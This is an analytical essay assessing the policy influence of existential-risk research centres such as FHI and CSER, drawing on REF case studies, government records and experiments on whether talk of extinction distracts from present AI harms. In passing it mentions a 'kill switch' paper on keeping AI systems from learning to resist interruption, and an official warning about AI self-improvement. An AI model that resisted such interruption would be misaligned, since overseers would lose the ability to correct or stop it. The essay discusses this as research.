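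The employment dates in Oxford's own staff table complicate some of its claims. The table says Dafoe joined the university in September 2018, ten months after the APPG met. Sandberg says he joined FHI in 2017, so he may have begun under some other arrangement. Oxford's claim about Miles Brundage is harder to reconcile with the table. Oxford writes that FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage" contributed to a report by OpenAI in April 2020, and that OpenAI would adopt several of its recommendations. But the table says Brundage left in August 2018, and by 2020 he worked for OpenAI. Other people at FHI did contribute to the report, but OpenAI was partly taking the advice of its own employee.

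Oxford's best evidence concerns the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose chief executive wrote in 2016 that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped convince him that the risks of advanced AI were important. The foundation went on to commit large sums to the subject, bringing its total since 2015 to $114.8 million by the time of the case study. His public change of mind and the money that followed show real influence, though on a private donor and not on a government. Oxford also quoted an emailed statement in which the foundation called FHI an "invaluable pioneer", but did not mention that the foundation had become FHI's most important funder.

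### CSER's witnesses

The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, also from 2021, makes a bolder claim. Its opening summary credits CSER's "research and lobbying activity" with getting governments and companies around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and take measures to reduce it. The university's public web summary, also titled *Existential risk*, repeats the claim but omits the word "lobbying" and the list of evidence.

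The table sets out that evidence for seven of the claims.

| What Cambridge claimed for CSER | Evidence supplied | Known connection with CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on FLI | A letter from FLI's president | CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn sits on FLI's board |
| Work with the Nuclear Threat Initiative | A letter from Des Browne, the Initiative's vice-chair | Browne was a visiting researcher at CSER |
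| Creation of the APPG for Future Generations | A letter from the APPG's own coordinator | CSER hosted the APPG's secretariat in its first year |
| A campaign for a future generations bill | A letter from John Bird, the APPG's co-chair | CSER advised on the draft |
| "Significant influence" on the EU White Paper on AI | Copies of the advice CSER sent | CSER wrote it |
| Inspiring Finland to commission a report | A letter from a professor at Tampere University | None stated |
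| New norms for publishing AI research | A letter from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits | CSER worked with it on a later report |

These letters have some value as evidence, because people who have worked with a centre often know best what it did. But the letters would probably have been favourable whatever the centre had achieved. The passage that Cambridge quotes from Browne's letter is only indirectly about CSER. It praises a collaboration between the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College for increasing "their respective influences". CSER researchers had contributed to that collaboration.

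The APPG's coordinator wrote that without CSER's research on representing future generations the group "would not exist". CSER's staff set up and ran the group, which collapsed in 2024 when it lost its only organiser, so it plausibly depended on them. Its dependence on the research is more doubtful. Cambridge traces the APPG to a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, co-written by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, but Hilton, writing as weeatquince, dates the group to 2017, the year before the paper. CSER's researchers supervised the paper and had very likely read a draft by then, but the case study doesn't mention one. The REF's rules may explain the emphasis on research, because CSER would have received no credit for an APPG that its staff had set up without a basis in research.

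Cambridge then had to show what the group had done. It cited five events in Parliament on technological risks, with talks by four CSER researchers, one of whom also wrote the APPG's report on the series. It said the group had advised civil servants and been mentioned in debates. It also cited an inquiry into long-termism in policy-making, launched in late 2019. Hilton said six years later that the inquiry's report had never been published. A nearly final draft exists, and he thinks the material is very good but now needs rewriting.

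Bird's letter is stronger evidence, since he had a seat in the Lords and a well-known magazine behind him and didn't owe his position to CSER. According to Cambridge, he confirmed that without CSER's work his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. That may be right, although Wales had passed a similar law in 2015 and he could have learned of it without CSER. The bill never became law. It was also a private member's bill, although the heading in CSER's guide is "Creating a UK Government Bill". The same mistake appears in the guide's reference to the "UK Government" APPG.

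The claim that CSER influenced the European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, has the least evidence. Cambridge wrote that the influence came through two written submissions and long discussions with the Commission's expert group, but the only evidence is copies of the submissions. Cambridge gave no dates for them, so a reader can't confirm that both arrived before the White Paper came out, and it did not identify any passage that CSER had changed. Showing that one sentence of CSER's advice resembled one of the Commission's would have been stronger evidence than both submissions in full.

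Cambridge also claimed that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, the 2017 report on how states could manage these dangers together. Among other things, it recommended rules for solar geoengineering research, and plans and exercises for engineered pandemics. Sandberg doesn't mention CSER in his account of the report's origins. He says the Global Priorities Project and Finland's foreign ministry organised a workshop, FHI joined them, and the report came out of it. One of the six authors, Haydn Belfield, started at CSER in January 2017, the month the report is dated.

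Both accounts could be true if somebody at CSER first interested the Finns and others then did the work. The professor in Tampere might well know, but someone at the ministry would have been a better source on why it acted. Cambridge did not name anything that Finland or any other government did as a result of the report.

The most surprising claim concerns the Pope's May 2015 encyclical on the environment. In May 2014 the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's management board, helped organise a workshop at the Vatican and urged the Pope to speak about climate change. A report followed in April 2015, and Cambridge says it "partly informed" the encyclical. It may have, but Dasgupta had been a leading economist for decades, and CSER had no postdoctoral researchers at the time of the workshop. Cambridge nevertheless told the philosophy panel that research by CSER's philosophers had made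 every impact in the case study possible.

### One report, two universities

Oxford and Cambridge both relied on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveyed how criminals, states and propagandists might use AI and how to stop them. It grew out of a 2017 workshop. Cambridge writes that CSER and FHI organised the workshop together, while Sandberg writes that FHI organised it. In its case study, Oxford credits the report to FHI researchers with "NGOs and other academic partners" and doesn't name CSER. Cambridge calls it "CSER's research output" in its own case study, but acknowledges FHI as a co-author in the next sentences.

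The report has 26 authors. Four of them appear in Oxford's staff table and four in Cambridge's. The other 18 include several more people with links to Oxford, as well as staff of OpenAI, a Washington defence think tank and a digital rights group. The REF allowed both universities to use the report, and each had contributed substantially, but anyone adding up the centres' achievements from the two case studies would count it twice.

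Cambridge wrote that the House of Lords and US government departments had cited the report. Cambridge's list of sources gives the citations as footnote 9 in the Lords committee's report on AI and footnote 3 in a US paper, *AI: Using standards to mitigate risks*. The US paper came from a programme, led by the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency, that brings government analysts together with people from companies. The low footnote numbers suggest that both citations are in the opening background pages, not in the recommendations. The citations show little more than that the drafters had come across the report.

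"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" seems to have had more effect on companies. It had suggested that researchers consider the risks before publishing their work. In early 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. Cambridge describes the decision to withhold it as being "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The decision started an argument across the field about openness, and CSER later helped the Partnership on AI to write guidance on publication. But Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, worked at OpenAI when it came out, and Brundage, its lead author, had joined them by 2019. OpenAI may have taken the idea from the report, or its staff may have put into the report something they already believed.

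### Work counted as impact

Hilton's complaint about policy groups, including those in effective altruism, applies to much of this. He thinks their impact reporting is generally poor because they present evidence of activity, such as the number of meetings they held or newspapers that mentioned them, as evidence of change. He finds other reports too vague to assess. CSER's guide counts more things as policy impact than most groups do. Its first example is "gaining new skills", which would include a researcher attending a training course.

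The centres describe their influence in terms that are hard to disprove. FHI says it "informed" a recommendation, CSER says it "inspired" a campaign, and both say they "contributed to" various things. It is almost impossible to show that evidence did not inform a committee that had read it. FLI's claim to have "helped shape" the EU's AI Act is similarly hard to disprove.

Neither 2021 case study mentions a proposal that a government turned down, even though ministers had not taken up Oxford's proposed commission. CSER's guide is franker, perhaps because it was not being assessed. It warns researchers that their advice may never be used and that it can be "difficult to track impact or to claim credit". Sandberg's final report on FHI has a section on where the institute failed, but it covers university politics, communication with the rest of Oxford and internal organisation. He does not list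 any policy that FHI wanted and did not get.

Sandberg includes a caveat that the case studies lack. He admits that his list of FHI's research topics "may look like claiming credit", and says that on many of them others were also early and often did most of the work of building the field. He presents FHI's role partly as a stable home that people in these new fields could visit. However, this caveat is about research, and his main list of policy successes, on the previous page, has no such caveat.

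The case studies promote the centres much as job applications promote candidates. That doesn't make them dishonest, and experienced readers presumably allow for it. But they stay on the public record as the fullest accounts of what FHI and CSER achieved, and nobody updates them. Hilton wants funders to demand better reporting. The REF's organisers could do this fairly easily by adding two boxes to the form, one for the most plausible rival explanation and one for what the government had done by the closing date.

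### Influence that is hard to see

The case studies also omit some of the attention the centres' work received. In 2016 the Commons committee mentioned that DeepMind was working with "academics at the University of Oxford" on a "kill switch", a way for people to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to resist. The committee was almost certainly referring to a paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Oxford listed the paper in its case study and quoted a kind remark from Orseau, but did not say that the committee had mentioned the work. A search for FHI's name in the committee's report would not find the passage either.

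Confidential advice is a bigger gap. CSER's guide says the centre's researchers contributed to an assessment of emerging threats at the Cabinet Office and to foresight work at the World Health Organization. If that work changed how officials look for new dangers, it would matter more than two footnotes. Cambridge mentioned neither contribution in its case study, possibly because it had no evidence it could show a panel. The REF's closing date also excluded anything after 2020, including *Future Proof* and the British government's 2021 statement that it took the long-term risk from AI seriously.

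The centres' critics have sometimes made the mistake of filling these gaps with guesses. In autumn 2023 Politico ran two long articles about money and advice on AI. The London article traced Sunak's new interest in extreme risks to people connected with effective altruism. The Washington article described fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies while a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy paid their salaries. In its headline, Politico called them a network that "took over Washington".

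Voters have good reason to want to know who pays the people briefing a senator, and the centres' own reports had not made this easy to find out. But the Washington article gave much better evidence of where the fellows worked and who paid them than of what any office did differently because of them. Inferring influence from the fellows' placements is the same step from activity to impact that Hilton criticises, here taken by people who disliked that influence. Three years later, Congress had still not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI.

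The London article is better supported, because people from GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did take government posts in 2023. But Sunak was also hearing about existential threats directly from the heads of the AI companies. Critics who believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have a reason to make its supporters look powerful, and so do centres applying for grants.

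## The argument that raising attention was the main achievement

Admirers and critics of the centres mostly agree that people in power talk about catastrophic risk more than they did in 2005. It is harder to settle how much the centres changed beyond the talk. A sceptic might argue:

1. Official attention to catastrophic risk has risen greatly.
2. The centres caused much of the rise.
3. The policy changes that anyone can trace to them are few and modest.
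4. So attention is their main achievement.

In his introduction to Brian and Hilton's 2021 report, Sam Hilton recalled that when he started running the APPG for Future Generations in 2019, he expected its first few reports to say that "people are talking about our ideas more but nothing significant has changed yet". Instead, he was "proud and also somewhat surprised" to be reporting two real changes. Both were government promises, and only the one on risk assessment has led to any reform, so his original expectation was about half right.

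Sandberg finds it striking how many of FHI's concepts have become "almost commonplace". He writes that AI governance, once "an eccentric pursuit", is now "taken seriously by world leaders and society at large". His list of what FHI did well covers working on neglected topics early, thinking long-term and hiring curious people, and includes no law or public body. But he also says *The Precipice* influenced policy in Britain and at the UN, so he would probably dispute the third premise.

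Cremer and Kemp, who worked at FHI and CSER respectively, criticise the field in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They reject the defence that its scholars merely explore ideas, and describe them as "rapidly and intentionally growing in influence". Their examples are the UN secretary-general's reference to existential risk, Boris Johnson's quotation from Toby Ord, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's advice to the British government. The first two are mentions and the third is access, so the examples mostly show attention rather than influence.

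### How far attention rose

The first premise is strongest in the case of AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. He said countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a G20 deal on this in 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In a transcript of the exchange, published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham reads out a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might one day improve itself without human involvement.

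Burnham spoke about the danger that FHI and FLI had put first, whereas five years earlier a prime minister had used Ord's words in a speech about coal and cars.

Other risks have gained much less attention. At the end of 2025 Britain's public risk register still left out supervolcanoes, and governments probably discussed nuclear extinction more in 1983 than they do today. For the period since 2005, the first premise is true of AI and, for a few years after 2020, of pandemics.

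### Who raised it

Many people gave these warnings before the centres did. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists asked in a manifesto whether humanity would put an end to itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, a process called "recursive self-improvement" in the AI Security Institute's letter. In 1998, seven years before FHI opened, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. The asteroid search counts especially against the second premise, because a government took practical action against an extinction risk without help from any of the centres.

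Even some of the founders' best-known work is older than their centres. Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, nine years before he helped to launch CSER, and Nick Bostrom's first paper on existential risk appeared in 2002. Credit for the attention those works received belongs to Rees and Bostrom rather than to their centres, which contributed by paying other people to continue the work.

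That work did spread. Cremer and Kemp found in May 2021 that Bostrom's 2002 paper and a 2013 sequel had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. They think this dominance is bad for the field, so they have no reason to exaggerate it. FHI researchers also helped to conduct a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi call this a "frequently cited fact".

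FHI also reached some of the people building AI. Demis Hassabis spoke at its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind. According to Sandberg, participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Twelve years later Hassabis was one of the executives who discussed existential threats with Rishi Sunak. He may well have been worried about such threats before the conference, which could be why he went, but few other institutions in 2011 would have invited him to talk about them.

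The second premise looks strongest for the years before ChatGPT. In 2021 British officials wrote that they took the long-term risk from AI seriously, when the technology gave them little reason to. Attention has risen much more since 2022, and the centres probably caused a smaller part of that rise. Price (2024) noted in *Big bang, low bar* that the question had reached "some surprising tables lately", including those in the White House and Downing Street. Price co-founded CSER, but he defended the concern mainly by pointing to the leading AI scientists who shared it.

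### Laws, public bodies and people

The third premise was easier to defend in 2021. Since then the European Union and California have passed binding laws on the most capable AI models, and Britain has set up a public institute to test them. These measures would be very large gains if they prevented a disaster. The centres can claim some credit for all three, though many other people also pushed for them. FLI had asked for stronger laws.

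The institute may be the most important achievement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called it "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety". It has no regulatory power, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that companies do not tell its researchers how they train the leading models. But its staff can get the prime minister's attention. They dated their letter 29 November, and Burnham read from it to MPs the next day, whereas a think tank could have waited months for a reply to the same letter. According to The Straits Times, the staff warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

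The third premise also tends to leave out people. Jade Leung helped to found GovAI at FHI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* page, then worked at OpenAI before joining the British government. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's adviser on AI, reporting directly to him and to the science secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). In September 2026 she gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with "a leading role" in establishing the institute.

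CSER also lent the institute one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, to lead a programme of research grants announced in May 2024. People from GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had taken government posts in 2023. The centres therefore helped to staff much of Britain's early work on AI safety, which was a change inside government even though it was not written into law.

Former members of the centres have had influence at the institute, but they don't control it. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, became its director in August 2026. He also "played a key role" in setting it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He succeeded Adam Beaumont, an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

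People who join a government also work towards its aims. When Leung changed jobs, the AI minister thanked her for building the institute, but also for an AI deal with Ukraine and for establishing "AI Growth Zones across the UK", areas meant to attract data centres. Encouraging data centres is not part of FLI's campaign for a ban on superintelligence.

It is also unclear how much credit an employer can take for a former employee's career. Leung might have reached government from OpenAI without ever working at FHI. FHI did produce an unusually large number of alumni for its size, partly by design and partly by accident. In 2018 it started a two-year programme for young researchers. Sandberg estimates that it offered only about 30% of its staff an extension after their first contracts. Many of the people who remained then left because of Oxford's freeze on hiring and fundraising. If the university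 had treated FHI better, fewer of its researchers might have gone to work in government.

Only a few changes are traceable to the centres so far. It is too early to tell whether they are modest, because that depends mainly on how the new AI laws and the institute perform.

### Whether attention and policy are separate achievements

Even if all three premises were true, the argument would still need a way to compare attention with policy. One way is to value attention by the policies it makes more likely. Suppose that a modest law already in force reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1%. Suppose also that a strong treaty would halve that chance, and that twenty years of books, speeches and open letters have made such a treaty two percentage points more likely. The attention is then worth 2% of 50%, or 1%, the same as the law. But nobody knows how much the attention has raised the chance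 of a treaty. It would be worth five times as much as the law if the increase were ten points, and nothing if there were no increase.

On this view, the claim that raising attention was the main achievement is partly a prediction about later laws. Attention and policy change are also hard to separate in practice. Britain's alarm about AI in 2023 helped focus its new institute on extreme risks, and in 2026 the institute's letter helped cause more alarm.

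There is still good reason to distinguish attention from policy change, as the APPG's own records show. Brian and Hilton counted press coverage and endorsements as signs of progress, because changes in policy "may take years to manifest". By that standard, the campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill did very well. John Bird's team led it, and it took about a quarter of the APPG staff's time. Sixty-six MPs came to drop-in sessions and the launch of a related report led to 266 pieces in the media, but the bill never became law.

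The APPG's paper on risk management took about an eighth of the staff's time. Its launch attracted a BBC journalist, more than 32 parliamentarians and some senior civil servants. Officials reviewed their methods, although COVID-19 had also given them reasons to. Of the two campaigns, the one with far more publicity achieved less, but two cases from one small group can't establish a rule. The civil servants at the risk paper's launch probably mattered more than most of the 266 media pieces.

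### Whether attention lasts

Attention is worth less if it soon disappears. The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how it does in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), an article about American concern for the environment. In his "issue-attention cycle", specialists at first worry about a problem that most people ignore. Some event then alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, another problem takes over the news, and the first one attracts interest only now and then.

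Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Extinction fully meets the first condition, since nobody has suffered from it yet. AI meets the second, because companies and their customers benefit from the technology that might be dangerous. It meets the third less well, because AI companies keep releasing new models for journalists to write about, whereas a supervolcano can go tens of thousands of years without erupting.

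Events from 2023 followed the cycle quite closely at first. The Bletchley summit took place during the period of alarm, and by the Paris summit of February 2025 governments were more worried about losing investment. But interest revived strongly in 2026, sooner than a simple reading of Downs would suggest.

Carol Weiss's account of ideas slowly entering officials' thinking implies that attention can build up even after the public has lost interest. "Recursive self-improvement" is a plausible example. When FHI opened, the idea was a topic for seminars and internet forums. In 2026 government researchers used the term, with a short definition, in a letter to the prime minister. Nobody can say exactly how it got there, which fits Weiss's account.

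These accounts are compatible. Downs noted that the agencies and programmes founded during a period of alarm often survive it, and that problems which have been through the cycle tend to get more attention afterwards than those which have not. Leung became the prime minister's adviser six months after the Paris summit, when governments had largely stopped talking about safety, and the institute went on testing models. For disasters in general, the pandemic left Britain with some new resilience posts but no independent body to keep asking about extreme risks, which makes it easier for the subject to fade. On this evidence, a short period of attention can be very valuable if somebody uses it to create an organisation with its own staff.

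### Whether the attention did harm

Some critics think the world would be safer if extinction had received less attention, partly because warnings about very powerful AI also attract interest in it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on AI risk, had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind to get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky did not work for any of the centres, but the criticism applies to them to some extent because he spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk and CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind.

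Altman may have been teasing a critic, and companies would very likely have built large language models eventually because they are so useful. But if the centres want credit for interesting Hassabis and others in the dangers of AI, they should accept that the same conversations may have encouraged people to build it. The effect on timing is unknown, but a few years could matter a lot if governments needed them to prepare.

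A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Price, went further. It claimed that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Later laws count against the second half of that claim. The EU's strictest duties for AI developers apply to models with systemic risk, and California's law explicitly covers catastrophic risk. In both places, worry about extreme dangers gave legislators a reason to regulate.

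Cremer and Kemp object to the advice that came with the warnings. They point out that Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next century, yet *The Precipice* and *Future Proof* recommended research into making advanced AI safe, but not delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp attribute this to a belief that nobody can stop a useful technology, and perhaps to a wish for the future it would bring. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, so on his view permanently giving up advanced technology would itself be a catastrophe.

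As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp give the American military's use of weather modification in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have discouraged further research. The comparison is only partly helpful, because weather modification was never very reliable or profitable, while AI is already a huge business. Cremer and Kemp's criticism fits FHI's work before 2022 much better than FLI's campaigns since then, which have called for the kind of moratorium they thought the field had neglected.

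Cremer and Kemp also warn about emergency powers. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to a threat by suspending ordinary rules and concentrating authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had already given the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons because of the danger of sudden nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. A government could try to justify almost any measure as a way to prevent human extinction.

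One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which FHI's Bostrom considered what would follow if an invention made it easy for individuals to destroy civilisation. He described a system in which everyone wore a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials watched for signs of danger. It was a thought experiment, but the paper had a box headed "Policy Implications", and in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. Cremer and Kemp fear that somebody else will use the argument, as Stalin used Marx, though they do not accuse such writers of wanting tyranny.

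None of the policy changes connected with the centres has worked that way. Governments removed the automatic trigger from the UN's proposed emergency arrangements, and the recent AI laws mostly regulate companies. There is weaker evidence of a move towards secrecy. Britain renamed its safety institute a security institute, a GCHQ official led it for a time, and The Star reports that it shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies. Some secrecy is sensible when research concerns ways to make weapons. Burnham also published the institute's letter and answered questions about it in Parliament, as one would hope in a democracy.

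### Whether it distracted from present harms

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, disinformation and job losses. *Nature* made it in an editorial whose headline urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Price replied that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk. He also argued that the two sides do not have the same burden of proof. Wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about one, so people need very strong evidence before they dismiss it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept for the whole species.

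That is a strong reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show that studying it has no downsides. Taken alone, the principle could justify spending any amount on a sufficiently terrible disaster, however unlikely. Price discusses this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, as do Cremer and Kemp. Price thinks it doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp doubt that those probabilities mean much.

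Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments to test whether warnings about extinction distract ordinary people. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers put people into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

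The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risks. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no figure for that study, and "n.s." means the result was not statistically significant after they adjusted for running many tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
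| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the February experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In the June experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

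One result does suggest distraction: in May, the existential headlines lowered the rating for the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result should not be dismissed. But the larger experiment in June found a small change in the opposite direction, also not significant. The method differed slightly, as participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in June rated all of them. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against a large effect on individuals, at least soon after they read a few headlines.

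The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a minister who spends an afternoon on extinction cannot also spend it on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes was also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

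The evidence about institutions is mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", partly because concern about immediate harms has sometimes grown alongside concern about extinction. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. But at the summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with extreme dangers, and the fourth with harm to democracy, rights and fairness. CSER's Avin joined the institute to lead a grant programme whose topics included deepfakes, so researchers from the centres do not always work on distant risks.

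In February 2025, British ministers told the renamed AI Security Institute not to work on bias, the clearest case of a public body abandoning work on a present harm. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have been the main cause, because ministers made the decision in the same month as the Paris summit, when official interest in extinction was unusually low. Critics could still fairly say that an institute founded on fear of catastrophe was always likely to drop work on bias.
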